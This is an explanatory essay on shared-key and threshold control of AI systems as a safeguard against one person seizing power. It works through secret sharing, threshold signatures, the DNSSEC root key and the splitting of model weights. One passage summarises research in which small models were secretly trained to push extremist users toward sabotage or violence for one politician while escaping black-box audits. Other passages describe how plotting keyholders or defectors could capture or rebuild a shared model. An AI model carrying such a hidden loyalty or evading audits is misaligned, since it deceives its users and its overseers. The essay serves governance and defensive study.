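# Shared keys to AI systems: requiring several people to approve what an AI does, as a way of sharing power

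## Why anyone would make an AI system answer to several people at once

Under shared-key control, an AI system runs, changes or carries out an order only when several people or institutions have approved. Each of these keyholders has a cryptographic key, essentially a very long secret number, and hardware or software checks the approvals before anything happens. The usual rule sets a threshold, such as approval by any three of five keyholders. Nuclear forces and ordinary computer security have long relied on rules that require two or more people. The newer suggestion is to use such rules for a political purpose, to settle who commands an AI system that could do the work of an army or a civil service.

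### Rulers and the people they need

The case for sharing control begins with the fact that, before AI, even dictators had to rely on other people (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025). They needed soldiers to fight, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy, so people who could refuse always kept some power. Soldiers have often declined to join coups, and in the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Another official did dismiss the prosecutor, so refusal does not always work, but rulers have to take it into account.

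Even a coup carried out by a small group of soldiers depends on thousands of other people doing nothing to stop it. Davidson and colleagues cite a coup in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60 troops in 1967, and one in Ghana that took ten soldiers in 1981. Both worked because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. A leader with enough robot soldiers would not need other people to stand aside.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, extends the argument to workers. A government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens than one funded by their taxes, and a government funded by taxes on AI would be in the same position as the oil-funded one. Strikes would also lose their force once machines could do the strikers' jobs. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so the comparison probably understates the change.

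### How one person could end up in charge

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors, all of which assume AI that outperforms top human experts at work such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. They do not expect this by default, since there would be pressure for systems that follow the law, but they worry that it could slip through. In one scenario, an army under threat from a rival buys robot soldiers that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Because leaders have legitimate authority, it is awkward to write rules telling a machine when to disregard them, and a crisis would leave less time to try. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), commanders will find AI faster than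 people and perhaps cheaper, which is a reason to expect armies to use such robots. The paper also raises the question of whether these systems can leave room for the human disobedience that mattered in the history of nuclear weapons.

It is harder to guard against a hidden loyalty, where somebody secretly trains a model to serve one person while it appears to follow its declared rules. If a company's AI systems already build their successors, its chief executive could have them pass the loyalty on until it reaches systems that armies use. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. A year later Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version. They trained small open models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to urge users with extreme views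 towards acts such as sabotage or political violence that would help one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to set it off. Auditors who saw only the models' outputs found nothing in their fixed tests unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then they seldom succeeded. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did pick out planted examples.

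The model in that experiment showed its loyalty in response to one kind of conversation, which is far from working flexibly for a secret master. The result still matters for shared keys, because people can't tell what a model has learned by counting approvals.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Few organisations can afford to build leading models, and they use them internally for months before release. Executives or senior officials inside those organisations could demand unrestricted versions that nobody else may use. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* treats this danger as closer than it was. Mythos, an Anthropic model, finds and exploits software flaws by itself, and the essay warns that an attacker could disable some of an army's autonomous weapons and take over others. That route still requires an army with enough such weapons to matter.

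### Shareable execution control

If the danger is that one person can command the machines, an obvious remedy is to require several people to give the command. Davidson and colleagues include a version of this among their candidate rules for military AI. Critch and Krueger (2020) had earlier called the idea "shareable execution control" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on how AI might cause human extinction. Each stakeholder would control some aspect of the system's execution. Their simplest example is a program that will not start until several users have entered their passwords. They also pointed to secure multi-party computation, in which several parties run a calculation together without showing one another their inputs. For people who distrust purely cryptographic controls, they suggested physically separate components held by different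 stakeholders.

Critch and Krueger argue for shared control mainly as a way to reduce racing and recklessness, rather than to prevent coups. Two developers who each expect the winner to control everything have reason to hurry, and less reason if both are sure of a say in the result. A group may also accept some danger to the whole world to advance its own agenda. A group with a different agenda would bear the same danger without the reward, so it has reason to object. They imagine two institutes, Alpha and Beta, each of which gives the other some control over its use of a new technology. This reasoning holds only while the parties want different things. Critch and Krueger list collusion as a pitfall, since partners could gain too much power over everyone else.

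Critch and Krueger also warned that stakeholders might shut down their parts so often that the system becomes useless and not worth sharing. They thought this could happen if many people doubted that the system was working correctly, which is also when a pause would be most valuable. And once a society depends on the system, stakeholders can threaten to switch it off to get what they want. Critch and Krueger would therefore make access revocable in cases of suspected abuse, but somebody has to hold the power to revoke it, and people could fight over that power too. They left open how many stakeholders should have to agree to a shutdown. It might be all of them for some systems and any one of them for others. The number needed to stop a system can also differ from the number needed to start it.

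Anthropic has proposed that the model itself refuse to help, which could work alongside shared keys. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, starts from the same observation about soldiers and officials. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. Refusal and shared keys fail in different circumstances. Someone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, may be able to train the refusal away. Shared keys could still protect a model that obeys anybody. If the keyholders agree with one another, shared keys do nothing to stop them, but a model that refuses might.

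### Keys, gates and thresholds

A digital signature uses two numbers made together, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. To approve an order, the owner's device combines the text of the order with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that this owner approved exactly this text, and the check fails if even one word has been changed. *Governable AI* (2025) writes this as verify(sign(*x*, private key), public key) = *x*, where *x* is the message, meaning that only the matching public key gives the message back.

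Requiring a signature only works if some piece of hardware or software, the gate, refuses to act without it. *Governable AI* proposes a strict gate that checks every command an AI issues and corrects any that the rules do not permit. Its security proof assumes there is a rule that makes every command acceptable in every situation, and that is a strong assumption to make about an army.

It also matters who controls the approval process. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) compares two set-ups for an AI agent that transfers money, with the same number of components in each. In one, a single party controls the agent, the service that approves transfers, the connection to the ledger and the credentials, so the party that wants the transfer also approves it. The other puts an independent boundary in the transfer's path. Requiring five people to sign an order would likewise fail to share power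 if one of them controlled the machine that counted the signatures.

The threshold is the number of signatures the gate requires. In the standard notation, *t*-of-*n* means that any *t* of *n* keyholders can act together and fewer than *t* cannot. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a design for holding people to account when they authorise AI agents, adds the necessary rule that each person counts once, however many times they sign.

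*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports laboratory tests of such rules. One model, Llama, was tested with a one-signer rule, a two-signer rule and a two-of-three rule. Actions based on false information never went through when there were too few corrupted signers to meet the threshold, and always did when there were enough. Another model, Nemotron, proposed protected actions in 40% to 50% of trials under several conditions where a false approval could not be valid. The threshold determined which approvals were valid but did not control what the model proposed, so the gate had to block those actions.

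The model's weights need separate protection, because anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model on other machines that don't require several people's approval.

### Three uses for the same lock

The most modest use is security against insiders. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an AI company could require several people's permission before anyone uses a model that lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. They consider senior executives the most serious threat, so the rule would have to bind them too. They concede that where two people must write and approve code, the two may conspire. The keyholders here are mostly employees, and if this safeguard fails, there are still courts and regulators outside the company.

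A second use is in a project shared by several states. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches one for building AGI, which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. But the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. As written, the United States could not unlock the weights by itself or stop six other founders from doing so. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the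 United States. The encryption and the kill switches are meant to keep the United States from taking the whole project for itself once AGI exists. Critch and Krueger's warning about shutdowns applies to the kill switches too, with nine governments in place of two institutes. If the lock failed, each state would still have its own army, economy and courts to fall back on.

The same lock could also secure a bargain among a few rulers who would otherwise fight over sole control, or who had seized power together. AI Futures, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has published one close to this, in which the government partly nationalises AI and the chief executive of the leading company becomes one of several members of an oversight committee. The group calls that degree of consolidation less than desirable. Its members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become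 dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI does not itself take over, and higher if a cabal counts as well. These are guesses not based on a model, but they show that people who study such outcomes take rule by a small group seriously. In such a bargain there may be no court or rival army left to enforce the terms, so the rulers would have to rely almost entirely on the lock.

A council of five people could share command of a country's AI-run forces. The drones, robots and hacking systems would carry out only orders signed by at least three members, so any of the ten possible trios could command them, but no individual or pair could. Blocking an order takes *n* − *t* + 1 members, where *n* is the size of the council and *t* is the number of signatures required, so here it would also take three. The forces would still function if two members were ill, abroad or dead. For the same reason,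 three members could leave the other two out of every decision. The theory of small coalitions addresses whether they would go further and expel them.

Nobody outside the council has a key. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a much broader arrangement, in which stakeholders set the minimum conditions a system must meet before deployment, and they authorise each use separately. In its example, stakeholders might accept a system for filtering job applications only on evidence that its bias is sufficiently low.

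### What exists and what does not

Key pairs, signatures and approval by several people are ordinary cryptographic tools in everyday use, but joint approval for AI agents is mostly at the stage of designs and laboratory tests. *HDP* (2026), a protocol that records what a human has authorised an AI agent to do, lets several people approve one after another. Simultaneous approval by some number of them is planned for the next version, and the protocol leaves enforcement to other software.

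Shared control of AI at the scale of states and armies exists only in proposals. Forethought qualifies its own scheme for dividing the weights with the words "if technically feasible." No known frontier AI system has keyholders who share command of it as a political settlement, and the fully automated forces that the council of five would command do not exist yet.

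## Splitting a key so that no one can use it alone

Forethought's plan to put nine countries in charge of an AI system's weights needs a key that any six of them can use together but no five can. Cryptographers have had a method for this since 1979, called secret sharing, in which each keyholder's piece is called a share. It works better than cutting the key into nine strips, because each country would then see a ninth of the key, making the rest easier to guess, and losing one strip would lock everybody out.

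*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them can open the cabinet and no five can. For each possible group of five, there must be a different lock that none of them can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme replaces the locks and keys with one number per person. George Blakley independently invented a different scheme the same year, according to LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing*, but Shamir's is easy to work through by hand.

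### Three shares out of five

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a quadratic, a curve whose equation goes up to *x*². Shamir proposed hiding the secret in a curve and giving each keyholder one point on it. The curve is a quadratic if three people must agree, and its equation goes up to *x*⁵ if six must agree.

Suppose five people are to share the number 7 under a 3-of-5 rule. Somebody has to deal out the shares. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and writes down

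*q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

The secret is the value of the curve at *x* = 0. The dealer gives the first keyholder the value at *x* = 1, the second the value at *x* = 2, and so on, then destroys the equation. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 17, so 21 becomes 4 and 34 becomes 0.

| Keyholder | 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*² | Share (modulo 17) |
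|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 51 | 0 |
| 5 | 72 | 4 |

Keyholders 3 and 4 both have a 0, but their shares still differ because each share combines a number with the keyholder's position on the curve.

To recover the secret, the first three keyholders use the fact that *q*(0) = 3*q*(1) − 3*q*(2) + *q*(3) for any quadratic *q*. Their shares give 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 0 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. Other trios use different multipliers. For keyholders 3, 4 and 5 these are 10, −15 and 6, and their shares give 10 × 0 − 15 × 0 + 6 × 4, which is also 24. The multipliers depend only on which keyholders take part, so they don't need to be secret.

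Keyholders 1 and 2 can work out that the secret is 24 + *q*(3), or 7 + *q*(3) modulo 17, but they don't know the third share, *q*(3). If it is 0, the secret is 7. If it is 1, the secret is 8 and the curve is 8 + 10*x* + 11*x*², which also passes through both of their points. Each of the 17 possible third shares leads to a different secret, and all 17 are equally likely because the dealer chose the other coefficients at random. The two keyholders know only that the secret is a number from 0 to 16, which an outsider would also know.

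A real key is far longer, and the scheme replaces 17 with a prime number large enough to hold it, so guessing is hopeless. Two shares fit every possible secret equally well, so even a quantum computer or a superhuman AI that had them could do no better than guess. This assumes that the dealer's random numbers were truly random and that the dealer did not keep them.

### The moment when the key is whole

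Shamir gave the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the company's key. The signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. The device stores no secret between cheques, so the company does not need to hide the device's contents.

For a moment, though, the device holds the whole key, so anyone who has altered it beforehand can keep a copy and sign alone from then on. The dealer poses a similar risk because they knew the secret from the start. A company might accept this if it trusts whoever set up the device. But if rulers share command of an army of robots, one stolen copy would give the thief sole command, and the others might not find out until the thief used it.

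With a threshold signature, several parties can sign without putting the key together. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), an invitation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to submit such methods, describes how this works in general. The parties jointly compute the same result as the ordinary algorithm, and the private key never exists in any single place.

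The Schnorr signature, a common type, shows how this can work. The signer picks a fresh random number *r*, then combines the message with a public value derived from *r* to produce a number *c*, and calculates *r* + *c* × key. The random number hides the key from anyone who sees the result. Because the final calculation uses only multiplication and addition, each keyholder can do part of it.

If *c* is 5 and the key is 7, as before, a single signer would calculate 5 × 7 = 35, leaving *r* aside, which is 1 modulo 17. With the key split, and still working modulo 17, keyholder 1 multiplies 5 by the multiplier 3 and the share 12, and gets 10. Keyholder 2 multiplies 5 by −3 and 4, and gets 8. Keyholder 3 gets 0. The three results add up to 18, which is also 1, and nobody has calculated the key.

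Without *r*, anyone who saw keyholder 1's result could work out that keyholder's share. So each of the three adds a random number. If these are 2, 9 and 4, their results become 12, 0 and 4, which add up to 16. A single signer with the whole key and an *r* of 15 (2 + 9 + 4) would also get 16. Working protocols add further steps, mainly to stop a dishonest keyholder from choosing a random number after seeing everyone else's.

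The gate that checks the signature needs no special equipment, since it receives an ordinary signature and verifies it with an ordinary public key. Brandão and Peralta require this of any proposal based on an existing NIST signature standard. The drawback for a ruling council is that a Schnorr signature made this way does not reveal which three members produced it, so the two who were left out can't tell from the signature who acted without them. A gate that collects separate signatures does keep a record of who approved.

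Joint key generation removes the need for a dealer. Each of the five keyholders picks a secret number, hides it in a random quadratic and gives one share of it to each of the five, including themselves. Suppose the numbers are 2, 9, 4, 1 and 8. They add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17, so the key is 7, but nobody sees the total. Each keyholder adds up the five shares they received, and the result is a share of the key, because adding quadratics adds their values at every point. Two keyholders who pool what they know have only two points on each of the other three quadratics, which isn't enough to learn anything about the numbers hidden in them.

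### Bad shares, stolen shares and unequal shares

During joint generation, a keyholder could sabotage a rival by sending a wrong number, and the rival would discover this only when the council needed that share, perhaps years later. Verifiable secret sharing lets the rival check the share on the day it arrives. Whoever deals the shares also publishes an agreed number *g* raised to the power of each of the curve's coefficients. For the curve above, these are *g*⁷, *g*³ and *g*². With numbers of realistic size, calculating a power is easy but no ordinary computer can work back from it to the exponent, so the coefficients stay hidden.

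Keyholder 2, whose share is 4, multiplies *g*⁷ by (*g*³)² and (*g*²)⁴ and gets *g*²¹. The parties have chosen *g* so that *g*¹⁷ = 1, so *g*²¹ equals *g*⁴. This matches the share, so the dealer was honest. The check weakens secrecy, because a large quantum computer could work back from the published *g*⁷ to the secret. Bare shares reveal nothing, however powerful the attacker.

Thieves may also collect shares one at a time over several years. Brandão and Peralta ask every team to discuss such attackers, and Shamir's paper already described one defence. The keyholders can replace the curve with a new one that has the same secret at *x* = 0. Adding 5*x* + *x*² to the example gives 7 + 8*x* + 3*x*², and the five shares change from 12, 4, 0, 0, 4 to 1, 1, 7, 2, 3. The first three still yield 7, since 3 × 1 − 3 × 1 + 7 = 7. A thief with two old shares, 12 and 4, who then steals keyholder 3's new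 share, 7, will calculate 36 − 12 + 7 = 31 and get 14 instead of 7.

Refreshing works only if people erase their old shares. It doesn't change the secret, so any three keyholders who kept their old shares can still rebuild it, even if they have left the council. Shamir noted that removing an executive's share means making it inaccessible even to the executive, and no one can prove to a suspicious colleague that they have kept no copy. If there is doubt, the council has to make a new key and get the gate to accept it. Whoever can change which key the gate accepts then matters as much as the keyholders.

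Some keyholders can have more shares than others. Shamir's company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one. With a threshold of three, any three executives can sign a cheque, or any two if one of them is a vice-president. The president can sign alone, so the key is not really shared. Extra shares also add network traffic, which matters in large groups but would hardly affect a council of five. Amit Agarwal and colleagues cut this traffic about fiftyfold for a committee of 100 members with 5,000 votes between them, in work that the International Association for Cryptologic Research listed in November (IACR, 2025).

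A constitution might instead require approval from each of several groups, as some voting rules among states do. Suppose an order needs approval from two of three generals and two of three judges. Requiring any four approvals out of six would not ensure this, because three generals and one judge could approve the order. The dealer can instead split the secret 7 at random into 10 and 14, which add up to 24, or 7 modulo 17. The dealer then shares the 10 among the generals and the 14 among the judges, each under a 2-of-3 rule. All three generals together can recover only the 10, from which they learn nothing about the 7. Brandão and Peralta keep the word "threshold" for convenience but also allow rules like this.

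### Where the standards stand

Secret sharing is more than 45 years old, but NIST has no finished standard for threshold signatures. It published drafts of its call for proposals in 2023 and March 2025, and the final version in January 2026. The call is for reference material, which NIST will use to decide what to recommend later. NIST still lists its 2022 notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft.

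Teams had to present a plan before they could submit anything, and they had done so in three rounds by October 2026. NIST lists 60 entries, including several schemes for joint key generation and verifiable sharing, as well as FROST, a threshold version of the Schnorr signature. The original deadline for complete submissions was October 2026, but NIST had still not confirmed a date in November. Brandão and Peralta expected a first report on the results in about 2027.

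A lock meant to last would have to resist quantum computers, which could break some current signature schemes, including the Schnorr family. By 2035, NIST plans to disallow its vulnerable signature standards except in combination with resistant ones. Three of the listed teams, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard designed to withstand quantum attack.

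The call also shows which attackers cryptographers can already handle. Teams must prove that their scheme protects the key from participants who cheat. If the attacker chooses whom to corrupt as the process goes along, teams need only give a reasoned argument, because proofs are much harder to produce. A scheme may also be accepted even if a single cheat can force the others to abandon a signature, provided its designers don't consider availability critical. Availability might well be critical for a government, so the designers of its scheme would want a way to identify the cheat and continue with someone else.

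### Capture and paralysis

A council that requires few approvals is easy to capture, but if it requires many, a few members can paralyse it. In 1979, Shamir described threshold schemes as ideal for people with conflicting interests who distrust one another, but warned that giving every member a veto could bring the group to a halt. He proposed choosing the number of members and the number of approvals required so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block.

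Simple probabilities illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. There are ten possible groups of three, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%. Suppose each keyholder also has a separate 10% chance of being unavailable when the council needs to act.

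| Rule | Chance that enough are corrupt to act | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Under the same assumptions, a single ruler would be corrupt 10% of the time and unavailable 10% of the time. The 3-of-5 rule cuts both risks by more than a factor of ten. Requiring unanimity makes capture almost impossible, but it stalls decisions two times in five even if no one withholds approval on purpose.

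The left-hand column depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is fair for lost cards and heart attacks but not for politicians. A member planning to take over a 3-of-5 council will approach the colleagues most likely to join until two agree. Someone who would never act alone may well join a pair who need only one more, since the plot is then sure to succeed and staying out may be dangerous.

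As a rough estimate, if each member's chance of corruption is still 10% but corruption only ever occurs in plots of exactly three, the chance of capture is 16.7%, nearly twenty times the figure in the table. This is because an average of half a member is corrupt, so a plot of three must occur one time in six. Under a unanimity rule, with plots of exactly five, the chance is 10%, compared with 0.001% in the table. A plot of five is harder to organise and keep quiet than a plot of three, so in practice a higher threshold would reduce the risk by more than the drop from 16.7% to 10%. How much more depends on the people, and can't be calculated by assuming that each is corrupted independently.

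A war, an epidemic or a bomb at a council meeting could also remove several keyholders at once. And if all five approve orders through the same software, an attacker can use one flaw to deceive all of them. Thieves have stolen cryptocurrency held under shared keys this way.

### The internet's root key

A shared key with a long public record helps protect the domain name system, which turns website names into the numbers computers use to find them. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the system's answers. The signatures form a chain, with the shared key, called the root key, at the top. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority operates this key and publishes the scripts, logs and photographs of the ceremonies at which people use it, along with outside audits, in *DNSSEC Information*.

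The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect interference, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Members of the internet community attend the ceremonies as witnesses, and some of them control access to the cards that the devices need. Kolkman, one of seven such keyholders for the site at Culpeper, Virginia, helped open the safe deposit box that holds the smart cards and found the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" (*29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, 2017).

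Normal use requires the credentials of three of the seven keyholders. A separate group of seven holds shares for recovering certain master material, and five of them must take part in a recovery. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* cites the official practice statement for both numbers. The higher threshold for recovery makes sense because recovery is seldom needed and can wait. According to LACNIC's *DNS root key signing*, four keyholders attended the east-coast ceremony in April 2025, one more than required. Some recovery shareholders have served since 2010, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* also names a dozen backups.

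For normal signing, the seven hold cards that activate a device containing the whole root key, not shares of the key itself. The arrangement therefore also depends on the device and on the staff who control the building. The ceremonies are good evidence that an organisation can run a shared key for many years without locking itself out, but weaker evidence about how rivals would behave if they shared one, because a volunteer who helped to misuse the root key would not gain control of a country.

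### The cryptologists' election

A stricter rule worked less well for IACR, whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers. In its 2025 election, members voted through Helios, a system that encrypted the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result, and all three had to take part so that no two could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes.

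One trustee, Moti Yung, then lost his private key for good. The other two supplied their parts, but nobody could count the votes without the third. IACR declared the election void and reran it with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December 2025. Yung resigned as trustee. A lost key in an AI-run army would be harder to put right, because there might be no way to start again. Either the machines would stop taking orders, or somebody would have a spare way in and could command them without the council.

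For the new election, IACR promised a 2-of-3 threshold and a written procedure for the trustees. With the 10% figures used above, the new threshold cuts the chance of a stall from 27% to about 3%, but raises the chance that enough trustees are corrupt from 0.1% to about 3%. Schneier (2025) reported the change in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and readers soon commented that any two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. One of them suggested a 3-of-5 rule. Adding a fourth trustee would have been enough, since a 3-of-4 rule still works if one key is lost and doesn't let any two trustees use the key on their own.

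## Dividing the model itself among several parties

In Forethought's plan for nine countries, any six could decrypt the weights. The computer that decrypted them would hold an unencrypted file that anyone with access could copy. Threshold signatures avoid this danger for a signing key, and several methods aim to do the same for a whole model, so that its owners must cooperate every time they run it.

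Dividing a model among several parties is much harder than dividing a key. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, applies a simple curved function and passes the results, known as activations, to the next layer. The model repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. A keyholder can help sign an order with a couple of multiplications, but a model with 70 billion weights needs about 70 billion per token.

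The owners of a model can each hold different layers, or they can split every weight into secret shares. They can also run the model on encrypted weights, or keep the weights in a protected chip that unlocks only when a quorum of them approves.

### Different layers for different owners

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party some of a model's layers. In its example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. To run the model, Alice puts the input through her layer and sends the activations to Bob, who finishes the calculation. In training, Bob also measures the error, corrects his own layers and sends Alice what she needs to correct hers. Either can stop the model by refusing to take part. The method adds little overhead, since the two parties together do the same arithmetic as a single owner would and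 only have to exchange activations and corrections.

A partner who walks out keeps their own layers and can train replacements for the missing ones. Martic and colleagues measured how hard this is, assuming a defector who has all the training data and every weight except the missing part. They compared two costs:

hardness = cost of retraining to a given level ÷ cost of first reaching that level

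A value of 1 means that replacing the missing part takes the defector as much training as starting from scratch, and a value near 0 means it takes almost none. The definition uses the fastest possible retraining method. Nobody can try every method, so the measured values are upper limits, and a defector could find a faster method than those tested.

They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, then reset one part at a time and retrained. Full recovery took 39% to 44% as much training as the original run for AlexNet, which has eight layers, and 34% to 36% for the 50-layer ResNet50. These figures vary suspiciously little from part to part. ResNet50's retraining schedule switched to smaller adjustments after 20,000 batches of images, a third of the length of the original run, and networks often make their last gains just after such a switch. Its figures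 may therefore depend more on the schedule than on which part was missing. A defector who accepted a worse model would need much less retraining. Getting ResNet50 80% of the way from untrained to its best took at most 10% of the training originally needed to get that far.

Agents that learn games by trial and error were generally harder to repair, because an agent that loses a layer also loses its skill at finding useful experience. On Atari video games, an agent called Rainbow needed about 70% of its original training to replace one layer, but only 39% to 52% if the defector had a record of its recent play. Partners would therefore have to guard such records as well as the weights. IMPALA, an agent trained on 28 levels of the game-like test environment DeepMind Lab, needed 39% to 51% of its original training.

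The type and location of the missing part mattered more than its size, as the results for A3C, another Atari agent, show. For each part, the table gives whichever of the two main retraining methods took less compute.

| Missing part of A3C | Number of weights | Cost of full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 8,192 | 66% |
| Second layer | 32,768 | 47% |
| Third layer | 36,864 | 39% |
| Fourth layer | 1,179,648 | 33% |
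| Output that chooses the action | 9,216 | 29% |
| Output that predicts the score | 512 | 11% |

The fourth layer has 144 times as many weights as the first but took half the resources to replace. So partners who hold equal numbers of weights may have very unequal power.

Simple splitting also gives every partner a veto. If a council of five wants any three members to be able to run the model, it can use the idea behind Shamir's padlocks. It divides the model into ten blocks, one for each possible pair of members, and gives each block to the three members outside that pair. Any three members then have all ten blocks between them. The weakness is that any two members lack only one block, so two plotters already have nine tenths of the model. They are in much the same position as the defectors in the experiments, who had lost a single part.

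Language models may be easier to repair than most of the networks Martic and colleagues tested. In a language model, as in ResNet50, each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them, so neighbouring layers can partly substitute for one another. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen use this to recover from computer failures during training in *All is Not Lost* (2025). When a block of middle layers is lost, they replace it with a weighted average of the blocks on either side and continue training. On a model with 500 million weights, this worked much better than using random numbers. The method does not work for the first and last blocks, which have only one neighbour and do more specialised work, unless training has prepared their neighbours to replace them.

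Blagoev and colleagues studied accidents during the training of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They did not measure how hard it would be to repair a finished frontier model, but their results suggest that a partner who holds only middle layers has a weak veto. Defectors also benefit from every additional layer they hold. In tests on small image networks, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found that attackers who had recovered more layers needed substantially less data to train the rest.

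### Parts that stop fitting together

When many participants each run a few layers of a model, a thief might collect every layer by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) set the goal of a model that many people train together but that no group can extract using less computing power than training it from scratch would take. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) describe a method that partly achieves this. The participants keep changing their layers in ways that cancel out across the whole model, so layers collected at different times don't fit together.

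Suppose one participant's layer multiplies its input by 6 and the next participant's multiplies by 5, so that together they multiply by 30. The two agree on a random number, 2. The first participant multiplies their layer by it and the second divides theirs by it. The layers become 12 and 2.5, and the product is still 30. Later they do the same with 3, and the layers become 36 and 5/6. A thief who copied the 12 before this change and the 5/6 after it would get 10 instead of 30. Real layers work the same way but need random matrices instead of single numbers. The method resembles refreshing the shares of a secret key, after which old shares can't be combined with new ones to recover the key.

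Changing the parts every 30 seconds slowed a model with a billion weights by about 3% and used 10% more memory. Long and colleagues then tested whether a thief could use a full set of parts collected at different times. Making the mismatched model work took at least 60% of the computing power required to train one from scratch. They ran these tests as simulations on a single machine, so a real network could be slower or leak in ways they did not examine.

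The method assumes that most participants are honest and that no group controls more than a small fraction of the computers. But in a council of five, members who plot together can copy their parts at the same moment, so that the parts fit together. Long and colleagues also warn that nobody can inspect the complete weights for safety. The five could be sharing a model with a hidden loyalty to one of them, and the other four would have no way to examine the whole model.

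### Secret shares of every weight

With secret sharing, each party holds a random-looking number, called a share, for every weight in the model. Too few parties together learn nothing about the weights. The parties also split the input into shares, carry out the whole calculation on shares, and combine only the shares of the final answer. This is the secure multi-party computation that Critch and Krueger suggested.

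Adding shared numbers is easy, because each party can add its own shares. To multiply, the parties need help from random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose they want to multiply a weight of 5 by an input of 3 and already have shares of two random numbers, 2 and 6, and of their product, 12. They jointly publish the differences, 5 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 6 = −3, which reveal nothing to anyone who doesn't know the random numbers. The answer is then

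12 + 3 × 6 − 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 = 15

The 12, the 6 and the 2 are the shared numbers, and everything else is public. Each party can therefore calculate its own share of the 15 without learning the weight or the input. The parties need new random numbers for each multiplication. If they used the same ones twice, the published differences would reveal how the secret numbers were related.

This gives much stronger protection than splitting by layers. A defector leaves with only random numbers, which don't make it any cheaper to train a replacement. The threshold also works as it does for a key, so any three of the five parties can run the model, but no fewer.

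The price is speed. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems that run language models and similar networks on shared or encrypted numbers. The largest model that anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion weights. That record dates from 2024, and leading models now have a trillion or more. Das and colleagues used the published results to estimate the time per token for larger models:

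| Method | 7 to 13 billion weights | 70 billion (estimate) | 405 billion (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with one-time keys from a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three parties with secret shares | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, mixing shares and encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Encryption only, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

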